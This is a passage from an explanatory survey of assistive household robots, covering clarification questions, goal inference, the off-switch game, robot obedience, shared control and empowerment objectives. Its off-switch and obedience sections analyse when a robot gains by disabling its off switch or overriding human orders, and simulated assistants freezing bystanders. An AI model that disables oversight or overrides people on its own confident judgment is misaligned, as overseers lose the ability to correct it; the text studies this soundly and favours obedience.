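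If the new situation comes from the same source as the old ones, the subset contains the right action at least 90% of the time. This holds even if the model is overconfident, because it then gives the right action low confidence more often, which lowers the cut-off and makes the robot ask more. The method also keeps the subsets small on average, so the robot doesn't ask for more help than it needs.

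The guarantee may not hold in a cluttered kitchen if the cut-off was calibrated in tidy test kitchens. It also requires the right action to be among those the planner considers. A 90% guarantee for each step is weak over a long task. If ten steps each had an independent 10% chance of missing the right action, all ten subsets would include it only 35% of the time. To get a guarantee for a whole task, such as making dinner, a designer has to calibrate on complete tasks.

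The rule also ignores the stakes. If two actions remain, the robot asks, even if the only choice is between two identical bowls. If one remains, the robot acts, even if a mistake would be serious enough that a small chance of it justifies a question. A good robot would therefore use calibrated probabilities in the sum above, so that its decision to ask reflects both the chance of a mistake and how much the mistake would matter.

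### Finding out through conversation

A robot can only offer a choice between plans it has already thought of, but a person asked an open question may mention something else. *Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) presents a method called GOOD, in which a robot talks with a person and updates a list of possible goals written in ordinary language.

To update its belief, GOOD prompts a language model to play a person with each goal in turn and measures how likely that person would be to say what the user said. "I'd like something sweet" is more likely to come from someone who wants cocoa than from someone who wants noodles. The list also includes an "unspecified" goal, for which the model plays a person with no stated aim. If the user asks for something refreshing, "unspecified" may fit better than cocoa or noodles, in which case GOOD prompts the language model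 to propose new goals. It drops goals that stay unlikely for several rounds. If "unspecified" is still the most likely goal after the update, the robot takes no action that round.

This gives the robot a way to notice that its list is incomplete. Ma and colleagues first tested the inference step alone, using multiple-choice questions with five answers. They reworded each answer four times to make 20 candidate goals, and the program had to match the original wording of the correct answer to one of its rewordings. It succeeded 94.4% of the time with an 8-billion-parameter language model and 88.3% with a 70-billion-parameter one. Adding the "unspecified" goal lowered these figures by one or two percentage points. Recognising a reworded answer is easier than working out what somebody wants from a hint, so the scores are probably close to a best case.

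They then had language models play the users in ten shopping tasks and five household tasks in a simulator. One comparison system skipped the list of goals and planned directly from the conversation. Another kept the list but asked a language model which goal was most likely. Human raters, who supplied 13 evaluations for shopping and 19 for the household tasks, scored GOOD significantly higher than the second system but not significantly higher than the first. Language-model raters preferred GOOD to the first system only in the shopping tasks. Using the probabilities clearly worked better than asking a language model to pick from the list, but it isn't clear that the list itself helped.

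GOOD also doesn't use its probabilities to decide whether to ask a question. Ma and colleagues had the robot ask one in every round, up to a limit of 20, and told the raters not to penalise inefficiency or repetition. The raters saw a description of what the user wanted instead of the conversation. A user who had answered 20 questions might have given lower scores.

### Asking less often

A robot that works with the same family for months should need to ask fewer questions over time. *Communication-Efficient Desire Alignment for Embodied Agent-Human Adaptation* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a simulated home called HA-Desire to study this. A language model plays a user who chooses goals according to underlying values and often describes those goals vaguely. The robot must do household tasks while learning what this user wants.

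The FAMER system tries to reduce communication in three ways. It reasons about the user's desires and filters out actions that don't serve them. Before it sends a message, it checks whether the question is redundant. It also extracts information relevant to the goal and keeps it in memory, so the robot can reuse answers and doesn't have to search the same cupboards again.

A repeated question interrupts the person as much as a new one, but has almost no value if the earlier answer is still current. Remembering answers can therefore save the person effort without making the robot any better at inference. Wang and colleagues report that FAMER significantly improved task execution and communication efficiency. In a later version, *Communication-Efficient Desire Alignment for Proactive Embodied Human–Agent Interaction* (2026), they also found improvements over existing methods with different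 language models.

The number of questions is only a rough measure of how much they disrupt the parent. Three short questions while the parent is unpacking the shopping may be less disruptive than one while the parent is settling the child. A memory like FAMER's also needs a way to discard outdated preferences, or the robot will keep fetching snacks that the family no longer likes.

*Assistance Without Interruption* (2026) rules out questions altogether. The robot must help without receiving requests, changing the person's plan, interrupting them or giving them more to think about. The paper's benchmark has about 2,000 training episodes, seven test tasks and three measures designed for this kind of help.

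This amounts to an infinite penalty for interrupting. In the dinner example, a ban on asking makes almost no difference at 92% confidence, where acting was already slightly better than asking. At even odds, a robot that may not ask gets 6.0 instead of 7.9. It would do better to find work that suits both plans, such as clearing the counter. A robot can also interrupt the cooking without speaking, for example by putting away a bowl the parent still needs.

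### Letting the person veto an action

The robot can announce what it is about to do and wait, instead of asking what the parent wants. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses this choice in a model with one decision. A robot is considering an action. The person knows the action's value to them, $U$, but the robot does not. The robot can act at once and bypass the person's control, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the action and let the person allow it or switch the robot off.

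Suppose an action is worth +4 with probability 0.6 and −5 otherwise. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 5 = 0.4. If the robot proposes the action to a reliable person, the person allows it only when it is worth +4, so deferring has an expected value of 0.6 × 4 = 2.4. The veto adds 2.0 by preventing an expected loss of 0.4 × 5.

In general, if $\pi(U)$ is the probability that the person allows an action of value $U$, the robot's incentive to defer is

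$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\pi(U)\,U] - \max\{\mathbb{E}[U],\, 0\}$$

With a perfectly rational person, this is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. The robot therefore has no reason to disable its off switch. This result depends on the person's decision giving the robot information about $U$. If the robot treated being switched off as a random event, like a power cut, it would gain nothing by leaving the switch in place.

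People make mistakes, however. If the person makes the wrong decision with probability $e$ whether the action is good or bad, deferring is worth

$$2.4(1-e) - 2.0e = 2.4 - 4.4e$$

This falls below 0.4, the value of acting at once, when $e$ is above about 0.45. The person could be little better than a coin toss and the robot should still defer. With an interruption cost of 0.5, the limit drops to about 0.34. The limit falls much further as the robot becomes surer that the action is good:

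| Probability of +4 | Act at once | Defer to a reliable person | Error rate above which deferring stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 2.4 | 45% |
| 0.9 | 3.1 | 3.6 | 12% |
| 0.99 | 3.91 | 3.96 | 1.2% |

A fixed error rate is perhaps unrealistic, because people tend to be more careful when more is at stake. Under noisily rational choice with β = 0.5, the person would wrongly stop the good action 12% of the time and wrongly allow the bad one 8% of the time. Deferring would then be worth about 1.96.

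Hadfield-Menell and colleagues work out the noisily rational case for a robot whose belief about $U$ is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\, \mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\, P(\text{correction})$$

Here $\pi'(U)$ is how quickly the person's willingness to allow the action rises with its value, and a correction means the person overrules the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how well the person's decisions track the action's value. The second term is what the robot would lose if corrections were random. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) drops the assumptions about the bell curve and the form of the person's mistakes, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

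Sometimes a robot should refuse to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and shouldn't offer the child an off switch. The car knows fairly well what it should do, and the toddler can't judge whether the car is doing the right thing.

Making a robot as unsure as possible, so that it always defers for safety, makes it less useful. In the paper's simulations, a robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to wait but reduced the value it produced, and the reduction was larger when it had more actions to choose from.

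The model also fits long tasks poorly because it assumes that the person's decision about the switch is the robot's only source of information, while a kitchen has many others. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot with other sources might have a reason to disable the switch, gather the information itself and then decide.

### When disobedience pays

A parent may also give a direct order that the robot expects to turn out badly. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, study a robot that receives an order at each step, updates its estimate of the person's weights and then either obeys or does something else. They define the *autonomy advantage* as the average extra reward from the robot's action $a_n$ compared with the order $o_n$:

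$$\mathbb{E}[R(s_n, a_n) - R(s_n, o_n)]$$

Milli and colleagues prove that if the robot's model is correct and each decision is separate from the next, the best robot does at least as well on average as one that always obeys. The best robot always obeys only if the person is perfectly rational.

In the dinner example, a parent with a speed weight of 0.2 and β = 0.5 orders the wrong plan on about 8% of evenings. An obedient robot loses 4.8 on each of these, or 0.4 per evening on average. A robot that has learned the weights can avoid this loss by cooking plan B anyway. If the parent is more erratic, with β = 0.1, the avoidable loss rises to 1.8 per evening, but each order gives less information about the weights, so the robot needs more evenings to learn them. Milli and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with ten actions and ten features per decision. Over time, the robot's obedience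 fell until it followed only the orders that were best for the person.

A robot that lacks one of the person's objectives can do harm by disobeying. Suppose the robot has correctly learned the parent's speed weight of 0.2. One night the parent orders plan A because the food processor makes smoother soup, which is worth 6 extra points to the parent. Plan A is then worth 9.6 and plan B 8.4. The robot has no objective for texture, so it treats the order as a mistake and cooks plan B, which leaves the parent 1.2 points worse off. In the simulations, robots that lacked some of the person's features disobeyed more than they should have, and some did worse than a robot that always obeyed. Extra, irrelevant features made the robot more obedient, and it still ended up with the full advantage. Designers who are unsure what people care about should therefore include too many features rather than too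 few.

The form of the utility function can cause the same problem. This kind of robot follows an order only if some set of weights on its list would justify it. If the robot assumes that utility is a weighted sum in which neither weight is negative, it can never obey an order for plan C, however often the parent repeats it.

Milli and colleagues propose a check for such errors. The robot estimates the weights by maximum likelihood, choosing those that make the orders so far most probable. After a single order, it would obey whenever some set of weights justified that order. So the robot obeys during a trial period and works out, for each order, whether it would have obeyed on that order alone. If it often wouldn't have, its model is probably missing something, so it keeps obeying after the trial. With a trial of ten orders, this robot did better than one without the check when features were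 missing, and equally well when none were.

The check would catch the parent who keeps ordering plan C but would miss the soup case, because a high weight on speed could justify an order for plan A. The simulations used randomly generated features and simulated people who really were noisily rational, so they show how the gain can reverse but not how often it would in a home.

A mistaken robot is more dangerous the more confident it is. The robot that thought a person liked speed, when they actually liked smooth soup, became 99% sure after two dinners. According to the off-switch table, a robot that sure has a reason to override anyone who errs more than about 1% of the time.

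Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should err on the side of obedience until their models are better. Their robot can only obey or override an order, but a kitchen robot could also ask about it. Suppose the robot thinks there is an 80% chance that the order for plan A was a slip. Overriding the order would then have a one-in-five chance of leaving the parent 4.8 worse off, an average loss of 0.96. Quickly asking "Food processor, even with the child asleep?" would mean a loss of 0.5. The parent might also reply that the food processor is for the soup, which would give the robot the objective it was missing.

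## Keeping the person in control

A person may not want a robot to overrule an order even when the robot is right to do so. The calculations about asking and deferring include the value of the dinner and of the parent's attention, but not the value of being the person who decides. The old man who wants to go on cooking for himself would lose something even if the robot made exactly the soup he would have made. Other people are glad to hand over the work but want to choose how the robot does it.

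### Overriding, pre-empting and closing off options

A robot can take control away from the parent in several ways:

- *Overriding a command* means acting against what the person has ordered. The parent turns the hob down, and the robot turns it up again because the soup is behind schedule.
- *Pre-empting a choice* means settling something before the person has had a chance to. The parent is still deciding between rice and potatoes when the robot puts the rice on.
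- *Closing off later options* means removing a possibility the person may want in future. The robot pours all the cream into the soup, and an hour later nobody can make the pudding.

Requiring the robot to obey every order would protect the hob setting but not the rice or the cream. The veto calculation doesn't fully protect the rice either, because a robot that was certain the parent wanted rice would gain nothing by waiting. The parent may not notice the missing cream until pudding. A count of the robot's actions that the parent undid wouldn't include using the cream, because the parent can't take it back out of the soup.

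How much in control people feel seems to depend more on who decides what the robot does than on whether it moves by itself. Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Preserving Sense of Agency*, showed 21 people a video of a household robot and described four ways of controlling it. Participants rated on a five-point scale how much in control they would feel. The differences below come from the study's statistical model.

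| Robot | Who decides what it does | Rating compared with steering it yourself |
|---|---|---|
| Learns from the user's demonstrations | User | −0.9 |
| Fully autonomous | Manufacturer | −1.9 |
| Steered remotely by a professional | Operator | −2.0 |

The robot that learned from its user acted by itself, yet it lowered the rating by less than half as much as the fully autonomous one. But the descriptions also differed in that participants read they could take over the learning robot with a controller, and that the autonomous one might start tasks unasked. In riskier tasks, such as making a snack for a child with allergies, participants were significantly more likely to prefer robots that gave them control. All participants were under 35, most were women, and none used the robots they rated.

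### Sharing the controls

In *shared control*, a person steers a robot and the robot adjusts the movement. This helps people who operate a robot arm with a joystick, because the arm can move in six or seven ways and the joystick in only two or three.

The best-known method is *policy blending*, which Dragan and Srinivasa set out in *A policy-blending formalism for shared control* (2013). The robot guesses which object the person is heading for, works out how it would move there, and averages its own command with the person's:

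$$a_{\text{out}} = \alpha\, a_{\text{robot}} + (1-\alpha)\, a_{\text{user}}$$

The person has full control when α = 0, and the robot does when α = 1. The robot usually raises α as it becomes more confident about the goal. Suppose the parent steers the arm straight ahead at 10 centimetres per second to reach the pepper, but the robot guesses that the goal is the salt and would move left at the same speed. With α = 0.3, the arm moves 7 centimetres ahead and 3 to the left each second, about 23 degrees off the parent's course.

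*Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (Javdani, Admoni and colleagues, 2017) points out two weaknesses of blending the person's commands with the robot's. The average of two good commands can be a bad one. If the parent steers left around a hot pan and the robot's route goes right around it, an equal blend sends the arm into the pan. Blending also gives no help until the robot is fairly sure of a single goal, and in a cluttered kitchen that may not happen until the arm has nearly arrived.

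Their own method keeps a belief over all the possible goals and updates it from the person's joystick movements. Once the person gives a command, the robot adds the movement with the lowest expected remaining cost, which is also how CLIPS chooses its actions. This lets the robot help before it knows the goal. If the parent might want any of three jars on a high shelf, the robot can raise the arm to the shelf straight away and leave the last few centimetres to the parent. The rule gives no weight to gathering information, but that matters less here because the person is always steering.

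### Faster help and less control

Javdani and colleagues first compared the two methods with ten people with robotics experience, who used joysticks to pick up a canteen, a block and a cup. The belief-based method was significantly faster and needed less joystick movement. But people felt significantly less in control with it and leaned towards preferring blending, though that preference wasn't statistically significant in such a small group. One participant recognised that the belief-based method was faster but still disliked "feeling it has a mind of its own".

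The task in the second study was harder and closer to what assistive arms are for. Participants without disabilities used a joystick to line up a fork above one of three bites of food. The analysis covered 22 people, who each made five attempts with each of four methods.

| Method | Who chose the bite | Time taken | Feeling of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joystick alone | Person | Slowest, level with blending | Highest |
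| Blending | Person | Slowest, level with joystick alone | Second |
| Belief-based | Person | Second fastest | Third |
| Full autonomy | Robot | Fastest | Lowest |

This time people significantly preferred the belief-based method to blending, even though they again felt less in control with it. They probably preferred it because it helped with the part they found hard, turning the fork to point downwards. That step took several changes of joystick mode and came at the start, when the blending robot's estimate of the goal was still uncertain. Blending assisted only 31% of the time and took 29 seconds on average to start. With the belief-based method, eight of the 22 participants never had to change modes.

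Full autonomy was the fastest method, but on average people ranked it below the joystick alone, although the difference wasn't significant. The fully autonomous robot took over the steering and also chose which bite to serve. Many participants complained about the robot choosing for them, including one who had wanted the marshmallow. The study therefore can't show how people would rate a robot that let them name a bite and then did all the steering, which might be the best arrangement for many people.

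When the camera's estimate of a bite's position was slightly off, the belief-based robot kept moving the fork back to the wrong place despite the person's corrections. Javdani and colleagues suggest detecting when this happens and reducing the assistance.

*The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (Collier, Narayan and Admoni, 2025) suggests that wrong guesses about people's goals are not the only reason they feel less in control. In the study, 24 people steered a robot arm towards an object under blending. The robot had only one goal, the correct one, and it changed only the arm's direction. The arm moved only while the person moved the joystick, at the speed the person set. Even so, higher values of α lowered people's sense of control, while improving performance.

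Collier and colleagues propose the angle between the person's command and the arm's actual movement as a running measure of lost control. In the pepper example, this angle is 23 degrees. They also gave participants a dial for setting α at any point during the task, so the robot doesn't have to guess how much help they want.

They also describe earlier research in which people with spinal cord injuries used a robot arm for three weeks, either under manual control or with full autonomy. Autonomy took significantly less effort, but average satisfaction at the end was higher with manual control. Javdani and colleagues add that the two took about equally long, so manual control didn't slow these users down. The rough pattern across the studies is that people accept less control when the help removes something difficult, and resent having less when they could have managed well enough alone.

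### Counting what a person can bring about

All these robots try to work out the person's goal. Another approach skips that step and tries to keep many outcomes within the person's reach. It uses a quantity called *empowerment*, which measures how much a person's actions can influence what happens later:

$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \max_{p(\vec{A})} I(\vec{A}; S_T \mid s)$$

Here $\vec{A}$ is a sequence of the person's actions starting in state $s$, and $S_T$ is the state when the sequence ends. The mutual information $I$ measures how much knowing the actions reduces uncertainty about $S_T$. The maximum is over all the ways the person might choose their actions. If every sequence leads to a predictable final state, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different final states the person can reach.

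Suppose the parent could make a salad, a soup, a stir-fry or a roast from the whole vegetables on the counter. Four possible dinners give $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits. If the robot chops everything, the roast is no longer possible and $\log_2 3 \approx 1.6$ bits remain. If it purées everything, only soup is left and the parent has 0 bits. A second bag of the same vegetables adds nothing, because it leads to the same four dinners.

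The outcomes also have to depend on what the person does. If the robot cooked one of the four dinners at random whatever the parent did, all four would remain possible, but the parent's empowerment would be zero. The person's empowerment was also zero with the literal robot that completed the tall shape wherever they put their block.

The robot doesn't need a list of goals for this calculation, but somebody has to decide which outcomes count as different. If soup with parsley and soup without it are separate outcomes, the robot gains as much by protecting the parsley as by protecting the roast.

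### Moving obstacles without knowing the goal

Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, trained assistants by adding the person's empowerment to the ordinary reward:

$$R = R_{\text{original}} + c\,\mathcal{E}_{\text{human}}$$

The original reward covers general matters such as avoiding collisions, and $c$ sets the weight given to empowerment. In the first test, a simulated person stood in the middle of a grid, with a heavy block on each side, and wanted to reach another square. The assistant could move the blocks but couldn't see the goal. The table gives results over 100 trials; the average number of steps excludes failures.

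| Assistant | Person reached the goal | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, one of them right | 100% | 2.6 |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 55% | 3.3 |
| Infers the goal from every square | 50% | 2.3 |
| Maximises empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |

Goal inference was best when the list of possible goals was short and correct. When it failed, the assistant had put a block on the true goal. The person then waited beside the block, which gave the assistant no further evidence, so neither of them moved again. An assistant that maximised empowerment would have moved the block away. Du and colleagues suggest combining the methods, for example by switching to empowerment when goal inference gets stuck.

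In another test of the idea, 20 people played *Lunar Lander*, a difficult computer game in which the player lands a spacecraft between two flags. A copilot program could change the player's commands. Exact empowerment takes too long to compute during a game, so the copilot estimated it by simulating ten random continuations and measuring how widely the final positions varied. People landed successfully 33% of the time with this copilot and 17% of the time with one trained without the empowerment term. They also rated their control of the lander higher, at 4.7 out of 7 compared with 3.6, but this difference wasn't significant after correction for the number of questions.

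The game also showed that if $c$ was too high, the copilot overrode the player and hovered. Because the player and the copilot fly the same craft, the simplified measure captures what the lander could do, regardless of who is steering. Hovering preserves all those possibilities, which landing would end.

### Learning which actions matter

Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, use a variant called *effective empowerment*. It measures the influence of the actions the person actually tends to take, instead of the greatest influence they could have:

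$$\mathcal{E}(\pi_H, \pi_R) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t\, I(a^H_t; s^+ \mid s_t)\right]$$

The symbol $s^+$ stands for a state a random number of steps in the future. Neural networks learn to predict this state both with and without the person's current action as an input. The robot earns more reward when knowing the action makes the state much easier to predict.

In the vegetable example, a parent who cooks each of the four dinners equally often has 2 bits of effective empowerment, while one who makes soup 97% of the time and each of the others 1% of the time has 0.24 bits. A robot using this measure therefore favours outcomes that the person pursues often, but does little to protect the option of a roast that the parent cooks once or twice a year.

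Myers and colleagues prove a link between this quantity and how well the person does:

$$\sqrt{\mathcal{E}} \le \frac{\beta}{e}\, J$$

Here $J$ is the person's average reward, so greater effective empowerment guarantees a higher minimum for that average. The proof assumes a noisily rational person, a long enough horizon and a world in which every state can be reached. It also averages over everything the person could want, treating strange goals as no less likely than ordinary ones. A robot in a kitchen can use its setting to make a better guess about the person's goals. The theorem gives no guarantee for a parent with particular tastes.

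They tested the method in *Overcooked*, a cooking game for two, with a simulated partner that imitated human players. The scores in three kitchens were:

| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Reward inference | AvE | Random actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate work areas | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

Effective empowerment scored highest in every test, none of which involved real people, but the methods it beat scored about the same as random actions or worse. It scored between 21% and 40% higher than random actions.

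In one episode, the robot waited for its partner to put an onion in an empty pot and then added another, although a second pot was nearly full. Its objective was designed to make it follow its partner's lead, but people waiting to eat might have preferred it to finish filling the second pot.

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and Tuyls, 2025) takes the idea beyond games and applies it to language models that help people write code. The assistant is meant to do the predictable parts and hand back control when an important decision comes up. It raised a simulated programmer's success rate on hard problems by an average of 192% compared with a model trained to imitate examples. The method learns from existing data and needs no further feedback from people. A kitchen robot could divide the work in the same way, peeling the potatoes and then leaving the seasoning to the parent.

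### When more options are not wanted

People often give up options on purpose. Myers and colleagues give the example of a couple who decide to have a child and will have far fewer places to go on holiday. An assistant that maximised the couple's empowerment would have a reason to discourage them.

In the dinner example, the parent has 2 bits of choice while the vegetables are whole and none once they are soup. If the finished soup is worth 10 to the parent and the robot values each bit at $c$, starting the soup gains 10 and loses $2c$. If $c$ is above 5, the robot would try to keep the vegetables whole all evening, much as the copilot kept the lander in the air.

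The value of $c$ should depend on the person. The old man may want to make every decision about his soup, while a parent at the end of a long day may be grateful not to make any. Keeping options open is then another objective whose weight the robot has to infer. The robot still has to learn what people want, but empowerment is a useful default while it knows little, and it can rely on empowerment less as its belief about the goal becomes reliable.

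*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) lists further gaps in the standard measure: it ignores people's limited rationality, ignores whether they attain their goals, and has no way to combine the interests of several people. The first gap matters because an option has little value to someone who would never work out how to reach it.

### When helping one person limits another

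A robot that clears the counter for the parent might pile everything on the table where an older child does homework. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, study this kind of problem in small grid worlds with a user, a bystander and an assistant trained to serve only the user. They say the assistant has *disempowered* the bystander if the bystander's empowerment is lower than it would be under an assistant that acted at random.

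The study generated 100 layouts for each of four sets of abilities and trained assistants either to maximise the user's empowerment or to infer and serve the user's goal. The table gives the share of layouts in which the bystander lost influence.

| What the assistant could do | Maximises user's empowerment | Infers user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
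| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

In some layouts the assistant stood on the square the bystander was trying to reach. In others the bystander started trapped in a corner, and the assistant left them there because freeing them did not help the user. Assistants that served an inferred goal and were able to freeze the bystander did so repeatedly whenever the bystander moved near the user. Yang and colleagues suspect that these assistants treated the bystander's movements as interference. The empowerment calculation already included random movement by the bystander, so assistants using it had less reason to stop them.

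The percentages measure how often the bystander lost influence, not how much they lost. The comparison with a random assistant also matters, because a random assistant would sometimes free a trapped bystander by accident. Leaving the bystander in the corner would not count as a loss of influence if the comparison were with having no assistant.

Yang and colleagues also tried an objective that adds the two people's empowerment together with equal weights. In 106 layouts, an assistant that served only the user had disempowered the bystander. The joint objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of these layouts and made no significant difference in the rest, but it significantly reduced the user's reward. Other weights are possible, and as Yang and colleagues say, there is no correct answer about whose options should come first. In a family, the people affected would have to decide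 that among themselves.

### Recommending instead of acting

A robot can leave every decision to the person by only giving advice, but it still has to choose whose weights to base the advice on. Bhat, Shi and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction*, where each participant played a soldier searching 40 buildings for gunmen in a simulated town. Before each search, a program recommends whether to send in an armoured robot first. Sending the robot takes about 15 seconds. A soldier who goes in without it loses 5 points of health if a gunman is inside. The participant makes the choice and can weigh health against time however they like.

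The program has to allow for trust when it learns these weights. In its model, a person with trust $t$ follows a recommendation with probability

$$P(\text{follow}) = t + (1-t)\,q$$

where $q$ is the probability, by noisily rational choice, that they would have picked that option anyway. Trust rises after a recommendation that served the person's weights and falls after one that didn't.

Suppose $q$ is 0.9 for a person who cares mostly about health and 0.1 for one who cares mostly about time. With no trust, the first person is nine times as likely as the second to follow the recommendation. With trust at 0.9, the first has a 99% chance of following it and the second a 91% chance, so following it reveals very little about which objective the person cares about. When trust is high, the program therefore learns mainly from refusals. A refusal is nine times as likely from the second person at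 either level of trust, because in this model people refuse only after consulting their own weights.

Bhat and colleagues compared three strategies. The *non-learner* assumed that the person shared its own fixed weights. The *non-adaptive learner* estimated the person's weights to predict their behaviour, but still based its advice on its own weights. The *adaptive learner* based its advice on the person's estimated weights. Fifty-four students at the University of Michigan each completed one mission with each strategy. For 30 of them, learning began from an informed prior based on data from similar people, and for the other 24, it began with every weight equally likely.

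| Starting belief | Measure | Non-learner | Non-adaptive learner | Adaptive learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed | Average trust (0–1) | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Informed | Advice followed (of 40) | 36.0 | 35.3 | 36.0 |
| Informed | Willingness to rely on it (1–7) | 4.3 | 4.1 | 3.7 |
| Informed | Performance | 61 | 60 | 56 |
| Uninformed | Average trust (0–1) | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Uninformed | Advice followed (of 40) | 28.2 | 28.7 | 35.6 |
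| Uninformed | Willingness to rely on it (1–7) | 2.2 | 2.4 | 3.6 |
| Uninformed | Performance | 46 | 49 | 52 |

Performance combines the health and time remaining, using the weights each participant stated before the mission.

Adapting from an uninformed start reduced people's frustration and significantly raised their trust, their willingness to rely on the advice and the number of recommendations they followed. Adapting from an informed start brought no benefit, and people were significantly less willing to rely on the adaptive learner than on the non-learner. Bhat and colleagues suggest that even small adjustments may have made the advice harder to predict. That would be a problem in a kitchen, where being in control partly means knowing what the robot will do next.

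The non-learner's results also differed greatly between the two groups, probably because its fixed weights suited the first group much better. If so, the study mostly shows that people trust advice that fits their priorities, whether the fit comes from learning or from a good default. A good default may be harder to find for families than for students at one university, most of whom ranked health above time.

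Adapting made no significant difference to performance in either group. The participants made every decision themselves, so they could ignore advice that didn't suit them. With an uninformed start, they rejected the non-learning robot's advice about 12 times in 40. They could not have done this if the robot had acted on the same wrong weights without asking.

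## Measuring whether the robot helped

A robot that acts on its own, rather than only giving advice, can leave people better or worse off. To find out which, a researcher has to compare what happened with what would have happened without the robot.

Patel and Chernova (2026), in *Robots That Take Initiative*, define help by this comparison. Let $\xi$ stand for everything the person and the robot did, and $\xi'$ for what the person would have done with no robot. $V$ is the total value of the goals the person reaches, $C_H$ is the cost of the person's actions, and $C_R$ is the robot's own cost in wear and electricity, which researchers often set to zero. Then

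$$\Delta V = V(\xi) - V(\xi')$$

$$\Delta C = \left[C_H(\xi) + C_R(\xi)\right] - C_H(\xi')$$

and the robot's help is $\Delta V - \Delta C$.

Suppose dinner is worth 8 to the parent and takes 6 units of effort to cook alone. With the robot, cooking takes 4 units, and the parent uses the spare time to read the older child a story, which is worth 3 and takes 1 unit. Total value rises by 3 and total effort falls by 1, so the robot's help is worth 4. A researcher who counted only effort would value the help at 1.

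The value of a result and the burden of an action both depend on the person. A meal is worth more to someone who is hungry, and an action is less of a burden to someone who enjoys it. If the old man likes stirring his soup, a robot that stirs it for him doesn't spare him any burden.

### Three levels of initiative

Patel and Chernova sort assistance by how much the robot has to work out for itself:

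- In *reactive assistance*, the robot knows the goal and how the person will go about it. This is realistic only in rigid settings, such as a production line with a fixed order of work.
- In *collaborative assistance*, the robot knows the goal but not the person's next steps. The parent has said that dinner is soup, and the robot has to see whether the onions or the stock come first.
- In *unprompted assistance*, the robot knows neither. Nobody has mentioned dinner, but it is half past five and the robot gets the big pan out.

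Only unprompted help spares people the work of delegating, but it is also the hardest kind to evaluate because there is no instruction to check the robot's actions against. For example, a robot that fetches a pan just before a parent would have done so is helpful, unless the family is going out, in which case the pan is a nuisance.

### Recorded data and users who react

Researchers have usually used recordings to test robots that help without being asked. A program replays a log of where people moved their belongings, the robot predicts the next movements, and the researchers count how many predictions match the log. Because the movements were recorded in advance, they don't change in response to what the robot does.

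Suppose the log shows the parent carrying a cereal bowl to the table at ten past eight, but the robot puts it on the counter at eight. A test against the log counts this as one wrong prediction. In a real kitchen, the parent might eat at the counter, carry the bowl from there to the table, or search three cupboards for it.

To capture such reactions, Patel and Chernova used *closed-loop evaluation*, in which the robot's actions change the home and a simulated user responds. In VirtualHome, they ran several weeks of routines for three simulated households from an existing dataset. A language model, GPT-4o mini, played the user. When the robot moved something unexpectedly, the model could leave it there, put it back, or take it straight to where the user needed it. A simpler scripted user followed the recorded routine, skipping movements the robot had already made and fetching objects from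 wherever the robot had left them.

Two earlier methods, SLaTe-PRO and STREAK, did far worse in the closed loop. Both learn a household's routines and carry out the movements they expect the user to make. Their F1 scores, which combine how many of a robot's actions are right with how many chances to help it takes, changed as follows:

| Method | Recorded data | User who reacts | Scripted user |
|---|---|---|---|
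| SLaTe-PRO | 0.634 | 0.216 | 0.264 |
| STREAK | 0.677 | 0.002 | 0.296 |

The size of the drop should be interpreted with care because the two kinds of score aren't on the same scale. Patel and Chernova also tested an oracle, a robot that knew every future movement in the log, and it scored only 0.617 with the reacting user, less than SLaTe-PRO scored on recordings. The oracle acted one time step ahead, so it couldn't help with several movements in quick succession. SLaTe-PRO's closed-loop score was still poor, at about a third of the oracle's.

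One reason for the drop is that mistakes lead to more mistakes. Patel and Chernova analyse a simple model in which each error makes the home look less like the robot's training data, which raises its error rate. Suppose the rate starts at 10% and rises by one percentage point with each error. After 90 errors, the robot is wrong every time. Reaching that point takes about 235 steps on average, and their bound shows that it happens within about 1,350 steps with at least 95% probability. The model leaves out repairs, such as a parent putting the bowl back, which would return the kitchen to a state more like the training data.

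People also change their plans when they get help. In another of Patel and Chernova's examples, a busy person always makes scrambled eggs, toast and hash browns. If a robot takes over the toast and hash browns, the person may have time to make an omelette with vegetables instead of scrambled eggs. A robot that learned from the old breakfasts isn't prepared to help with the omelette. A test that uses recorded behavior can't reveal this problem because the person's actions in the recording don't change when the robot helps.

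### Scoring a day's help

Patel and Chernova classify the user's actions by comparing them with the log. A *skipped* action is one the robot has made unnecessary. A *corrected* action is one the user must take differently because the robot put something in the wrong place. An *undo* is an extra action that reverses something the robot did. All other actions are *done as is*.

Suppose a user would take 100 actions alone. With the robot, they skip 25 and correct 10, which leaves 65 done as is, and they add 7 undos. The net saving is 25 − 7 = 18 actions. For the F1 score, skipped actions are successes, undos and corrections are false alarms, and actions done as is are missed chances:

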